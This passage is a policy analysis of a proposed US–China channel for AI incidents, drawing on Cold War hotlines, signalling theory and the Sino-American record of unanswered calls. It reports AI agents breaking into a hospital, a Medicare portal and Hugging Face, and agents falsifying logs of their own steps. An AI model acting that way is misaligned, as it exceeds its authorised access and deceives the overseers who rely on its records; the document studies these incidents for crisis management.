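| Washington–Moscow hotline | December 1962 | June 1963 | August 1963 |
| Satellite circuits for the hotline | By summer 1971 | September 1971 | January 1978 |
| Facsimile for the hotline | May 1983 | July 1984 | 1986 |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | March 1968 | May 1972 | May 1972 |
| Defense Telephone Link | Early 2000s | February 2008 | 2008 or later |
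| US–China cybercrime hotline | September 2015 | June 2016 (procedures) | August 2016 |
| US–China space link | Unclear | Unclear | By 2024 |

Most of the long delays before an agreement had political causes. The Soviet Union took more than two and a half years to accept talks on naval incidents, which then needed only eighteen days of negotiation. If both leaders want an AI channel, setting one up in about a year seems realistic. If one of them is only willing to discuss it, the Defense Telephone Link is probably a better guide to how long it would take.

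### What the two governments would have to settle

The first choice is the channel's scope, because most other choices depend on it. The US working paper of December 1962 said it was neither necessary nor desirable to list in advance every situation in which leaders might use the hotline. That works when a head of government decides whether to send a message, but a duty officer needs a list. In comments to VOA, Melanie Sisson divided possible AI incidents into two types, accidents or unexpected behaviour during research, and deliberate attacks that use AI. The governments would have to decide whether the channel covers both, and how to treat an event that nobody can classify yet.

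A threshold then determines how serious an event must be before one side sends a notice. Paul Triolo suggested to VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Taken literally, this could produce many trivial notices. Kyle Chan expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, which would reduce the number of notices but delay some warnings until after the harm had happened. The threshold could instead depend on what the sender knows at the time. For example, A might have to notify B once a company cannot stop an agent of its own that it knows is inside a network in B.

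Each government also has to name an office to run the channel. The 1963 *Memorandum of Understanding* required both sides to designate the agencies responsible for the link and let those agencies settle technical questions between themselves, so diplomats didn't have to reopen the agreement whenever equipment changed. With China, choosing the office may be the difficult part. Seven Chinese bodies, including the public security ministry and the state internet office, sent representatives to the first cybercrime dialogue in 2015. An AI channel would concern several of them and some others, and China would have to make one body responsible for it.

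The choice of medium and language looks easier. Text suits a warning that someone must translate and forward, and each side can write in its own language, as on the 1963 line. An AI channel would also need to carry attachments, such as server addresses and samples of an agent's code, which engineers can read without much translation. Encryption is more delicate, because neither government wants to reveal its best methods. In 1963 the United States sold the Soviet Union the encoding machines for the Moscow end. Each government prepared the key tapes for its own outgoing messages and gave them to the other's embassy in its capital.

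Beijing is 12 or 13 hours ahead of Washington, so a desk that keeps office hours in one capital will be closed for most of the working day in the other. The 1963 memorandum avoided this problem by requiring continuous operation, but it did not oblige anyone to reply or even to confirm receipt.

An AI agreement could require each side to acknowledge messages within a set time. Freeman and McFarland think the text link that Ruhl suggested would let a lower-level Chinese official do this without committing the government to anything. The agreement could also set a deadline for the first useful answer. In 2015, the United States and China agreed on guidelines for cybercrime requests that tried to do this by setting expectations about what a request should contain and how soon the other side should respond.

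The governments would have to agree on separate confidentiality rules covering who may read a notice, whether the receiver may publish it, and whether prosecutors or trade officials may use it against the company that lost control of its system. Without limits on that use, the sending government's officials would have good reason to say as little as possible.

A test can check a channel's equipment or the people who use it. The first message on the 1963 hotline was the typing-test sentence about the quick brown fox, which showed that the machines printed every letter. An exercise, such as the April 2016 cybercrime exercise, can show whether the officials at each end know whom to call. For AI, it would be worth including a company's engineers in the exercise, since the officials will need them in a real incident.

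Finally, someone has to review the arrangement. The annual naval meetings are a good model because the people who reviewed the rules also had to follow them. The two governments also promised routine reviews of the cybercrime hotline, according to the December 2016 summary from the U.S. Department of Justice.

### Which decisions need domestic law

Two governments can settle most of these matters by executive agreement. The 1963 memorandum took effect the day the negotiators signed it, without waiting for a legislature. Offices, hours, language, tests and reviews need money and staff, but probably no new legal powers.

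Lee and Hedlin argue in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that leading AI companies in both countries do not provide the information an incident channel would carry. No US federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Some states have passed reporting laws, but federal bills have stalled in Congress. The White House accord on super intelligence commits its signatories to finding and fixing safety problems, but sets no deadline and does not require them to notify a regulator. President Trump's Super Intelligence Force is working on ways to report incidents, but it is not a regulator, and its recommendations would need to be backed by enforceable measures.

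China has more authority over its companies and, as the earlier delegation list suggests, many agencies to exercise it. According to Lee and Hedlin, its internet regulator has recently demanded safety testing and safeguards against loss of control. Yet some agencies lack technical capacity, and many of the best experts work in private institutes that cannot compel a company to open its models or logs, according to a Slovenian version of the same article, Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*. China already has one reporting duty, under a 2023 regulation that makes companies report "illegal content" to the government, according to Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). That duty was written for chatbots that produce forbidden text, not for agents that break into foreign hospitals.

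Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation and nuclear power, and found that systems that help an industry learn from mistakes seldom also punish the people who made them, because the prospect of a fine discourages reports. With an AI channel, the government might also pass a company's report to a foreign rival, which some companies might fear more than a fine. A law could require companies to report the most serious incidents while limiting what officials may share abroad, perhaps to what the other country needs to stop the harm.

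The law should also let other people report. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife in which most reports came through one main system, but at least ten others contributed. In the hospital case, a cloud provider that rents computing power to the AI company might notice the agent before the company does.

A government can receive a good report and still lack the people to understand it. This capacity also depends partly on law, since legislatures approve the funding. Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of the main US testing agency for AI at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart.

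### An agreement on autonomous incidents

The National Security Commission on AI suggested an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement, and the Center for a New American Security developed the idea further. It would borrow from the 1972 naval agreement, and Ruhl describes its purpose as reducing the risks from autonomous systems. The naval model is attractive because it combines rules of behaviour with contact between professionals, so when something goes wrong, the two sides already have a standard for discussing it.

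Most of the 1972 provisions have a plausible equivalent. A military could give several days' notice before testing a drone swarm near the other side's ships. Named officers could exchange information after an uncrewed craft behaved strangely, and operators could meet every year to review these incidents. Based on the 1973 protocol, the two sides could also ban the use of uncrewed craft to rehearse attacks on civilian vessels.

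The equivalence weakens once a craft is out of contact. In 1972 a complaint about a dangerous manoeuvre eventually reached someone who could order the captain to stop, but an officer who receives a complaint about a stray swarm may have no way to call it back. The naval model also does not cover civilian systems, so it would not help the hospital.

Some critics reject even the naval version for the United States and China. UNCLOS Debate's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* sets out three objections: a Cold War instrument would cast the relationship in the wrong terms, China has broken promises in the South China Sea, and international rules against collisions already cover the problem. The last objection has little force for AI, which has no comparable body of rules, but the one about broken promises applies fully. Beijing has a different objection. Freeman and McFarland report that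 it tends to see codes of conduct as a way of legitimising American military operations near China. It might see a notice of drone tests off its coast the same way.

### Benefits and costs

A dedicated channel would have a clear remit, so an officer who receives a message on it would know that it concerns AI and which form to use. A narrow remit could cause arguments about which incidents belong on the channel, especially when a hospital's technicians do not yet know whether a person or a program is in their network. Either side should therefore be able to use the channel when it only suspects that AI is involved, and hand the case over later if it turns out to be ordinary crime.

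Staff on an AI-only channel would understand the subject, which matters most when they have to judge a message quickly. But serious incidents may be rare, and people with enough AI knowledge for this work are scarce and expensive. Miller (2021), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, answers the complaint that hotlines sit idle by calling them a low-cost insurance policy, while admitting that governments can also use them to send threats. That argument is strong for a nuclear hotline, where one use might prevent a war and the standing cost is some equipment and a few translators, but it is weaker for a channel staffed by AI engineers. Triolo's suggestion of placing the staff in existing safety institutions answers the complaint better, because they could test models when no messages come.

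Political attention is useful mainly at the start. Two presidents got the cybercrime hotline running in under a year, and President Kennedy (1963) could present the Moscow line to the public as a first step towards wider agreements. But attention can also lead people to mistake the announcement of a channel for the achievement. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in November 2025 that the American and Chinese militaries would set up new channels, Freeman and McFarland called it a longstanding ritual. They describe a pattern in which China suspends contact during a crisis and negotiates new arrangements afterwards, because the negotiations help repair relations. They warn American officials not to take this as evidence that Beijing wants to talk quickly in the next crisis.

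They still think such negotiations help with routine military contacts and with diplomacy after a crisis. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) likewise argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly. A symbolic channel can do some good, provided officials know it is symbolic. The two governments could reduce the confusion by announcing that an AI channel is open only after each has answered an unscheduled test message from the other.

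Delay is a disadvantage of creating a new channel, but its length has varied, and some upgrades to old channels took longer than setting up new ones. A new channel's lack of a track record is harder to fix. When an AI channel opens, neither government will know how the other behaves on it under pressure, and they may not find out for years. The Washington–Moscow hotline had the same problem. It had been open for almost four years before the exchanges of June 1967, in which the United States explained the movements of its fleet in the Mediterranean.

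## Whether a warning is believed

If country A tells country B that nobody ordered the hospital intrusion, B has to consider that A would say the same if it were guilty. Russia, for example, would have denied the 2016 election hacking whether or not it was responsible. The Washington Times (2020) reported growing fears among military and intelligence officials that new crisis lines with China could be used for deception.

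### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender gives up nothing by sending it and isn't bound by it, and the receiver can't check it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel set out the standard model in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). A sender knows how serious a situation is, a receiver chooses the response, and the sender always wants a somewhat stronger response than the receiver would choose if fully informed. The receiver allows for exaggeration, so the sender can convey only a rough range, such as "minor" or "serious". The ranges get broader as the two sides' interests diverge. In the paper's worked example, messages carry no information once the two sides' preferred responses differ by a quarter of the scale of possible situations.

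Even rivals can therefore learn something from cheap talk if they want roughly the same outcome. After a real accident, A and B both want the agent out of the hospital, but after an attack, A wants B to relax while the damage continues. When B hears from A, it doesn't know whether there was an accident or an attack.

A sender can overcome this problem by doing something that a liar would be unwilling to do. James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways to do this. A government can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, or tie its hands with a public commitment that voters would punish it for abandoning. The paper is mainly about threats. Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) applies similar reasoning to states that want to show they are harmless. A gesture is reassuring if only a peaceful state would be willing to make it.

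In the hospital case, A could make the company switch off every copy of the agent worldwide. An honest government would lose some business by doing this, but a hostile one would lose its operation. A could also invite B's investigators to question the company's engineers. This is closer to tying hands, because most of the damage would come later, to a government that lied.

Public commitments are hard to make over a confidential channel, but private diplomacy can still convey information. In *Efficient Secrecy* (2007), Shuhei Kurizaki argued that a private threat can work because the other government can give way without public humiliation. Robert Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010) adds that a private threat is risky because the other side may respond by arming or looking for allies, which gives a government that isn't serious a reason not to make one.

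Both arguments partly apply to admissions. B's leaders can accept an explanation in private without looking weak, and A gives up the chance to stay anonymous by sending one. If the intrusion was deliberate, A would lose a lot by identifying itself before B had traced the agent, but almost nothing by calling the intrusion an accident afterwards. The same message should therefore persuade B more if it arrives before B asks.

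### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, shows how much the sender's habits matter. Suppose, with invented figures, that before hearing from A, B puts the chance of an accident at 0.3 and of a deliberate attack at 0.7. A sends a notice after 80% of accidents. In the other 20%, the company misses the incident or officials decide to say nothing. Suppose A would also send a false notice after 20% of deliberate attacks.

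Out of 100 such intrusions, 30 would be accidents, producing 24 notices, and 70 would be attacks, producing 14. When a notice arrives, the chance that it follows an accident is 24 out of 38:

P(accident | notice) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

The table repeats the calculation for other rates of false notices and also shows what B should believe if it expected a notice and none came.

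| Share of attacks followed by a false notice | Belief in an accident after a notice | Belief in an accident after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.87 | 0.08 |
| 20% | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 80% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

In the bottom row, A is as likely to send a notice after an attack as after an accident, so B learns nothing from it. Suppose B will retaliate unless it thinks an accident is more likely than not. The same notice then prevents retaliation if the false-notice rate is 20%, but not if it is 60%.

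The last column shows a risk of having a channel. Once B expects to hear from A after most accidents, it will treat silence as a sign of an attack. If A is silent only because its company failed to notice its agent, B's belief in an accident could still fall from 0.3 to 0.1. Poor domestic reporting also makes the notices that do arrive less convincing. If A sent a notice after only 40% of accidents, B's belief in an accident after receiving one would drop from 0.63 to 0.46.

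B's starting belief also matters. If relations were so bad that B began at 0.1, the original notice would raise its belief only to 0.31. The Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis* describes how both sides tend to miss signals or read catastrophe into them when relations are poor. The manual is based on more than 15 years of simulations and dialogues with Chinese participants.

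Officials don't calculate like this in a crisis, and B could not know A's false-notice rate. B would have to guess the rate from the kind of channel, the person sending the message and any evidence included.

### What could keep false notices rare

Warnings sent through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers have an advantage because the centers have a record of accurate missile launch notices. Washington and Moscow can detect each other's launches with their own sensors, so a false notice would probably be discovered. Some of the trust built on launch notices should carry over to an AI notice on the same link. But a government that reports routine launches honestly can still lie about a more important event, and the other side is more likely to believe the lie if that government has a long honest record.

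An AI-only channel starts without a record of accurate warnings. It could build one by carrying reports of small incidents, such as an agent from A that probed a few servers in B and left traces B can find for itself. This favors a fairly low notification threshold, even though that would mean more trivial notices.

The sender's reputation can help make a warning believable on direct lines between leaders or military chiefs. A general who expects to call the same counterpart next year has something to lose if the counterpart catches him lying. He has less to lose if he is about to leave his post.

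B must also be confident that the person giving the warning speaks for his government. The Quincy Institute lists uncertainty about which channels are authoritative as one of the signalling problems that American and Chinese participants share. B might hear from a general, an embassy and the company's press office in one afternoon. If their accounts differed, B could mistake ordinary confusion for a failed cover story.

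Technical contacts and AI-only channels can offer evidence that the receiver can check. If A gives the time the agent entered the network and the account it used, the hospital's technicians can compare both with their own records. A match shows that A knows about the intrusion, but an attacker would know about it too.

A command from A that shuts down the agent is better evidence of an accident, because it helps the hospital recover sooner and an attacker who wanted the hospital offline would avoid sending it. If A would send a working command with 90% of its true notices and 30% of its false ones (again, invented figures), B's belief in an accident would rise from 0.63 to 0.84. The command would be weaker evidence if the agent had already copied the patient records, because an attacker who wanted the records would lose little by ending the intrusion.

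### Why proof is hard to give

The best evidence about intent, including the agent's task and its log of its own steps, is in A. The log may be wrong even if A's government is honest, because the agent may have falsified it, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to do. A company could make later edits detectable by regularly sending an outside party a fingerprint of the log, which is a short code computed from the file. The code does not reveal the log's contents, but it will no longer match if somebody changes the file. Fingerprints would not expose entries that the agent falsified from the start, or an innocent-looking task that A's government wrote as cover.

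B could learn more by giving the same model the same task in a test network. If the model broke into a mock hospital's systems several times without being told to, A's story would look much more plausible. Earlier joint work on testing methods would help the two sides agree on what such a test proves. But the test would give B access to A's model and show B how to repeat the intrusion.

Sharing a full log has a similar drawback, since it may reveal the model's abilities or an unfixed security flaw. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) suggests limits for talks on model testing that would also matter here. He thinks neither government should explain how it prompts models to disclose sensitive data, or share specialised knowledge in fields such as biology that could increase the danger. He also wants Washington to work closely with AI developers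 to avoid accidentally revealing intellectual property or national security information. They could do that kind of review before a scheduled meeting, but during an incident they may have only an hour.

A could first send whatever B needs to remove the agent, then send logs once lawyers and intelligence officials have cut the sensitive parts. The first release might persuade B to postpone retaliation. To check the rest, the governments could agree in advance on engineers from a third country who would read the full log and report only whether it supports A's account. This would require B to trust the engineers and A to show them its secrets.

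### The reassurance of October 2020

The fullest public record of an attempt at reassurance on a US–China line comes from the last months of Donald Trump's first term. The main American figure was General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Milley wrote in a memo to the Senate, *General Milley's Engagements with the People's Liberation Army Leaders*, that several Chinese scholars were alarmed in August 2020 that Trump would provoke a conflict with China to win the November election. He wrote that Chinese military officials said in September that their leadership had the same worry.

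A trivial detail, the patches worn by American airmen at a drone exercise in California, may have made this worse. The patches showed a drone over a red silhouette of China. Responsible Statecraft's *Were the US and China really on the brink of war* (2021) describes how the Chinese tabloid Global Times treated them as a sign of war preparations. By mid-October the Chinese military was accusing the United States of preparing to attack Chinese interests in the South China Sea. On 21 October, foreign media claimed that all five of China's theatre commands were on high alert.

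Washington responded through several channels. Defense Secretary Mark Esper had officials in his policy office, a couple of levels below him, send a back-channel message that the United States had no intention of attacking, according to Axios' *Mark Milley's crisis*. Esper also postponed a planned exercise in Asia until after the election because he did not want Beijing to see more American planes. On 22 October he directed Milley to contact his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng. Milley's staff began arranging the call through the defence attaché's office in Beijing on 26 October, and the generals spoke on 30 October.

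This was a secure video conference on the Defense Telephone Link, though press accounts often describe it as a phone call or a back channel. Milley says he used the link for all four of his conversations with Li between December 2019 and January 2021. The two militaries had already agreed to exchange crisis notices on it by audio and video, under the Department of Defense's *Military Crisis Notification Mechanism for Use of the Defense Telephone Link* (2015). Official records differ on how many calls the two generals held in 2020. The Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2021) counts three, while Milley lists two.

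Only the generals appeared on screen, but both had staff present. Milley told senators that eight people sat in with him and that he reported on the call within 30 minutes (Rev, *Gen. Mark Milley Testimony on Calls with China Transcript*, 2021). He summarised his message as "We are not going to attack you." *Peril*, the book by Bob Woodward and Robert Costa that made the call public, gives a fuller version, quoted in the Washington Times (2021). In it, Milley also promised to call Li before any attack, and Li replied that he took Milley at his word.

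Unofficial contacts helped Washington learn of the fear. Freeman and McFarland attribute part of the success to Track 2 channels (talks between non-officials with access to their governments), which passed Chinese concerns to the American defence establishment. They do not name the channels. Daniels (2020), in *Avoiding a Taiwan Crisis*, describes one set of talks where the subject came up, but does not say whether anyone told the Pentagon. In October, participants from mainland China said they were seriously worried that Trump might provoke a conflict to improve his chances of re-election. The Americans argued that a war would not help him. Nobody raised the idea when the same people met again in December, but the election was over by then.

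The Pentagon judged the October contacts a success, according to Stars and Stripes (2021). Its evidence included a public statement by a Chinese defence ministry spokesman, also reported by Global Times (2020). Breaking Defense's *One of the largest shifts in global geostrategic power* (2021) quotes him as saying Esper had made clear that the United States "had no intention of instigating a military crisis against China". But the spokesman said this on 29 October, the day before Milley's call. Beijing was already repeating the American assurance in public, so Esper's earlier messages deserve at least part of the credit for the success.

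In the South China Morning Post's *China feared US was trying to provoke a reaction*, an unnamed Chinese military source suggested that Milley's first call had not settled Beijing's concerns. When Trump dismissed Esper on 9 November, the Chinese military lost an American counterpart it considered reliable. Later that month an American rear admiral made an unannounced visit to Taiwan. According to the source, the Chinese military asked American attachés in Beijing and sent a messenger to the US consulate in Hong Kong to find out whether this meant that some people in the Pentagon supported a plot by Trump.

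Milley's staff had asked for another video call on 18 November, but the generals did not speak again until 8 January, after a Chinese request on New Year's Eve. Reports that Chinese forces were lowering their readiness came on 30 January, ten days after Trump left office. Beijing had feared Trump, so his departure may explain the change better than either call.

Several Trump officials deny that there were any Chinese fears to calm. John Ratcliffe, then director of national intelligence, said no intelligence had justified the call, and former aides to other senior officials gave The Washington Times similar accounts. A former State Department official told the newspaper that Beijing had long used supposed fears of attack to influence American decision-makers. On this view, Beijing was feigning fear and Milley believed it. The Track 2 discussions and the unnamed military source suggest that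 at least some Chinese were really worried, though scholars and anonymous officers can also repeat an official line. The intelligence behind Milley's decision is still secret.

If the fear was real, the episode is modest evidence that a reassurance sent over an established line can be believed. Milley and Li had already spoken on the link in December 2019 and April 2020, so Li knew both the link and the caller. China wanted to hear this message, but it has refused calls on the same link when it saw less reason to talk. Esper also postponed the exercise, a concession that China could observe for itself, and nobody can tell how much Li would have believed without it.

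Milley's claim was also easier to test than A's would be, because he was making a prediction that every day without an attack supported. A's claim is about the past, and B will not know whether someone ordered the first intrusion even if A's agents never enter another hospital's systems. Milley could also speak with some authority about American military plans, whereas a general calling about the hospital would be vouching for a company's account of its own software.

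## Whether the other side answers, and how soon

Even a message that B would believe can't help the hospital if it arrives after the damage is done. Response time runs from the start of an incident to a useful reply and has five parts: detection, domestic reporting, the decision to notify, transmission and the decision to reply.

### Where the time goes

Detecting an incident and reporting it to a government can take far longer than any exchange over the channel itself. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered an Australian Medicare portal, one of two incidents that VOA cites to show why governments want an AI channel. OpenAI learned of it in August, at least 44 days later. The Australian government learned of it on 10 September, at least ten days after OpenAI and 84 days after the event.

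VOA's other example, the attack on Hugging Face, ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, on 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

Governments cannot use a channel to warn each other about something nobody has noticed. A channel can speed up detection only if the victim notices first and its government asks the other government to look. Domestic reporting depends on each country's own rules, whichever channel the governments use.

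The choice of channel matters more for the decision to notify. If the two governments have already agreed on a threshold and a form, officials don't have to argue about either during the incident. Washington may be slow here too. Morris and Marcrum (2022), in *Another “Hotline” with China Isn’t the Answer*, argue that American agencies are poorly equipped to coordinate in a crisis with China. The National Security Council would be the natural hub, but they doubt it has enough staff to coordinate the Pentagon, the State Department, the Pacific command and the Beijing embassy. They would rather fix that than install another hotline.

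Transmission has been fast since the 1960s. On 5 June 1967, the first day of the Six Day War, a message from Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin reached Washington at 7:59 a.m. It was the first substantive message on the hotline, according to an *Editorial Note* by the State Department's Office of the Historian. The notes on *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin* show that Johnson approved his reply at 8:47. American operators sent it at 8:57, and Moscow received it at 8:59.

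The reply took an hour, including two minutes for transmission and ten between approval and sending. During the other 48 minutes, translators worked on Kosygin's text while Johnson and his advisers decided what to say. Johnson had already been awake for nearly four hours, according to the archive's notes on *Original hotline message, Kosygin to LBJ, 6/5/67, 7.47 AM*. Another of Kosygin's messages in the same exchange took four minutes to reach Washington and 13 more to reach the president, according to the Office of the Historian's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*.

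Faster equipment would save little of that hour. To shorten the delay much, a new channel would have to help officials decide sooner, and American designers have little control over how Beijing decides.

### The American and Chinese record

Most of the public evidence on how quickly Beijing answers comes from six incidents in which Americans tried to reach the Chinese side.

| Incident | Route tried | Delay | Outcome |
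|---|---|---|---|
| US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, May 1999 | Presidential telephone | Nearly a week | The presidents spoke on 14 May |
| EP-3 collision, April 2001 | Embassy calls to the foreign ministry | 10 to 12 hours | A meeting that evening; China held the crew for 11 days |
| *Impeccable*, March 2009 | Military telephone | About 24 hours | Military officials talked |
| Seized underwater drone, December 2016 | Ship's radio | No reply beyond confirming receipt | A weeklong standoff |
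| Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, August 2022 | Calls from the defence secretary and General Milley | No answer during the crisis | Military contacts broke down |
| Chinese balloon, February 2023 | Defense Telephone Link | Call refused | Public explanation five days later |

American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999, which Washington said was a mistake. President Clinton wanted to telephone President Jiang Zemin that weekend to tell him this and to ask for help with the crowds that had trapped the American ambassador in his embassy in Beijing. Jiang did not take the call. But on Monday he talked to Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, on the Moscow-Beijing hotline, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hotline Between China, U.S. Runs Cold in Crisis* (1999).

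Clinton had also sent a written message offering to talk when Jiang was ready, and the White House spokesman said "the ball would be in his court." The two presidents did not speak until the night of 14 May, according to *Chinese and U.S. Presidents Held Phone Conference* (2000), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Jiang said he had already received a letter from Clinton and an account of Clinton's meeting with the Chinese ambassador, so the apology had reached him by slower routes before the call. An American official called the delay "inexplicable" in congressional testimony that month, which the USC US-China Institute published as *The Effects on US-China Relations of the Accidental Bombing* (1999).

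Accounts of the 2001 collision between a Chinese fighter and an American EP-3 surveillance plane give delays of 12 or 24 hours. *Remembering the 2001 Airplane Incident Between China and the United States* (2009), by Tang, then China's foreign minister, puts the collision at 9:07 a.m. on Sunday 1 April. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, spent the day trying to reach the foreign ministry. Darryl Johnson, then a State Department official, recalls in ADST's *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016) that the ministry received Prueher at 7 p.m. In The Wire China's *Eleven Days, Part I* (2026), Prueher remembers an urgent summons at about 9 p.m. The 12-hour figure thus measures the time from the collision to the first official contact, which was actually between ten and twelve hours.

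Morris and Marcrum write that China answered no calls for 24 hours, citing John Keefe, who worked at the embassy and called it "the day of phone calls not returned". This cannot be true of all contact, because Tang, Johnson and Prueher each put the first meeting on the day of the collision. Tate (2001), in *U-S Plane China*, also reported that the meeting had taken place in a dispatch dated 1 April. The 24-hour figure might fit calls from Washington to senior leaders.

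American officials complained that week about how long the crew was cut off. In Scoop's *US Navy Admiral Describes Aircraft Incident* (2001), Admiral Dennis Blair, the American commander in the Pacific, said that 18 hours after landing the crew still could not contact their unit or families. In the Christian Science Monitor's *Waiting game for US plane*, Prueher complained that they had been cut off for 32 hours. The foreign ministry had promised American officials a meeting with the crew on the second day, but its promise did not bind the military, which was holding the crew and did not let the officials in until late on the third.

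In March 2009, Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship, the *Impeccable*, in the South China Sea. The US military called China on a hotline. "No one answered. It just rang," Kristen Gunness, then an adviser to the head of the US Navy, recalls in Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline*. The two militaries talked about 24 hours later. Calling diplomats might not have helped, because the Chinese foreign ministry was probably "out of the loop from the outset", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2009).

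In December 2016 a Chinese vessel seized an American underwater drone. According to Freeman and McFarland, the crew acknowledged American radio messages asking for the drone back, then ignored them. Neither Freeman and McFarland nor Morris and Marcrum found signs that anyone used the Defense Telephone Link. The National Security Archive reports that China at first refused to return the drone and that the standoff lasted a week.

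When House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and General Milley could not reach their Chinese counterparts. The Arms Control Association's *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications* reported that military contacts broke down afterwards and that the two sides later restored them.

When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in early 2023, Beijing first met questions from American diplomats with silence and then shared information slowly, apparently because it did not think the balloon was a big issue, according to Chen (2023) in *A Crisis in Communication*. Within hours of an American fighter shooting the balloon down, US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call on the Defense Telephone Link, but China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe, declined. Five days later, Wei's ministry said that Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere"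 for a conversation.

The 48 hours' notice that Elmgren and Koh describe applies to routine calls on the link. The 2015 rules published by the Department of Defense waive it in a crisis and call for a written yes or no within 24 hours. If the requested official is unavailable, the receiving side may offer someone else. The call should preferably take place within 48 hours of the request. But the arrangement is voluntary, and either side may refuse a call. The two sides were also supposed to review every proposed call at an annual meeting, which might have shown whether refusals had a pattern.

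The public record probably makes Beijing look less responsive than it is. Refused calls make news because one side complains, but both sides may classify a call that calms a crisis. Milley's successful reassurance in October 2020 became public only through a book. Chen mentions two other calls that got through. In 1998 Clinton used the presidential line to ask Jiang to help dissuade Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons, and in January 2021 Milley and General Li talked for over an hour after the attack on the US Capitol.

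Nobody outside the two governments can calculate a success rate from this. Still, some of the harshest complaints come from officials who could see the secret record. In Breaking Defense's *‘Destabilizing and dangerous’*, the Pentagon's Ely Ratner said that Milley and the American commander in the Pacific were not getting through either, and that China had stopped lower-level talks. Morris and Marcrum quote Kurt Campbell, President Biden's coordinator for Asia, as saying that the hotlines tended to "ring endlessly in empty rooms".

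### The comparison with Moscow

The US–Soviet hotline carried more traffic. Washington and Moscow used it almost two dozen times during the Six Day War, according to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*, which also lists uses in the wars of 1971 and 1973 and under President Reagan. Freeman and McFarland count dozens of uses in all. These totals include messages that were not attempts to settle anything, such as President Carter's objection to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, which *Was There Really a Red Telephone Hotline During the Cold War* describes.

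Simon and Simon found in *The Soviet Use of the Hotline in the Six Day War* that Moscow began most of the 1967 exchanges. Johnson's quick replies to Moscow are therefore weak evidence of how fast Moscow would have answered an unwelcome American message. Simon and Simon also point out that no earlier scholarly study had examined whether the hotline deserved the praise both leaders gave it.

The difference from the Chinese record is still large. Soviet leaders saw the line as a tool they could use for their own purposes. No Chinese official used a hotline to warn or question Washington in any of the six incidents above, though the Chinese military did request the January 2021 call with Milley.

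### Why Beijing does not reply

Freeman and McFarland argued in January 2026 that Chinese leaders see hotlines as "seatbelts for speeders", which encourage American forces to take risks near China because a telephone call can limit the consequences. On this view, Beijing has a reason not to answer, since Washington may be more careful next time if it cannot easily resolve a crisis by phone. Chinese strategists also describe crises as opportunities to show resolve and gain leverage, and a quick conversation might waste those opportunities.

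Freeman and McFarland also think that most Chinese officials could not reply quickly even if they wanted to. American officers fairly far down the chain of command may make decisions in real time. Their Chinese counterparts have to wait, which can take days, while the top leadership consults the relevant parts of the party and government. Beijing also considers crisis lines a distraction from what it calls the root cause of instability, Washington's refusal to accept China's political system and core interests.

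Chinese authors put more weight on the balance of power. Hu Bo of Peking University, as Freeman and McFarland summarise him, argues that China, unlike the Soviet Union, is not a military equal of the United States and so cannot safely be as open in building and negotiating these arrangements. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University writes that Beijing "prioritizes building its retaliatory capability over reassurance and risk reduction" and maintains a high level of secrecy. The Chinese military's 2020 textbook *Science of Military Strategy*, which Morris and Marcrum quote, tells officers to "carefully design the way, channel, timing, and degree of information release", so an officer following it will not pick up the phone until he has decided what to reveal.

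Tang, then a minister, says he told Prueher that the 2001 collision was "not a technical matter" but a political and diplomatic one, and that American pressure only made the Chinese public angrier. He also resented that the US Pacific Command published its account six hours after the collision. According to ADST, Washington also put out a short statement before Beijing had replied, and the Chinese objected that Washington should have handled the matter at a much higher level.

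Morris and Marcrum read Chinese silence mainly as a strategy of stalling until Beijing has the most leverage. The people who dealt with the 2001 collision describe something closer to confusion. Blair says in The Wire China that he learned at a later seminar in Beijing that five different reports had gone up from Hainan, including separate ones from the navy, the army commander, the senior party official and the governor. Chinese participants confirmed that the leadership "just hadn't figured out what to do."

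Johnson adds that the foreign ministry apparently had no round-the-clock operations centre and that most senior leaders were out of town that morning planting trees. Tang was on his way to France. Tang confirms that the ministry took directions from the party leadership, but he disputes Johnson's impression that everything stopped when Jiang left for Latin America. According to Tang, Jiang put Hu Jintao in charge before leaving, and Tang met Prueher the same day.

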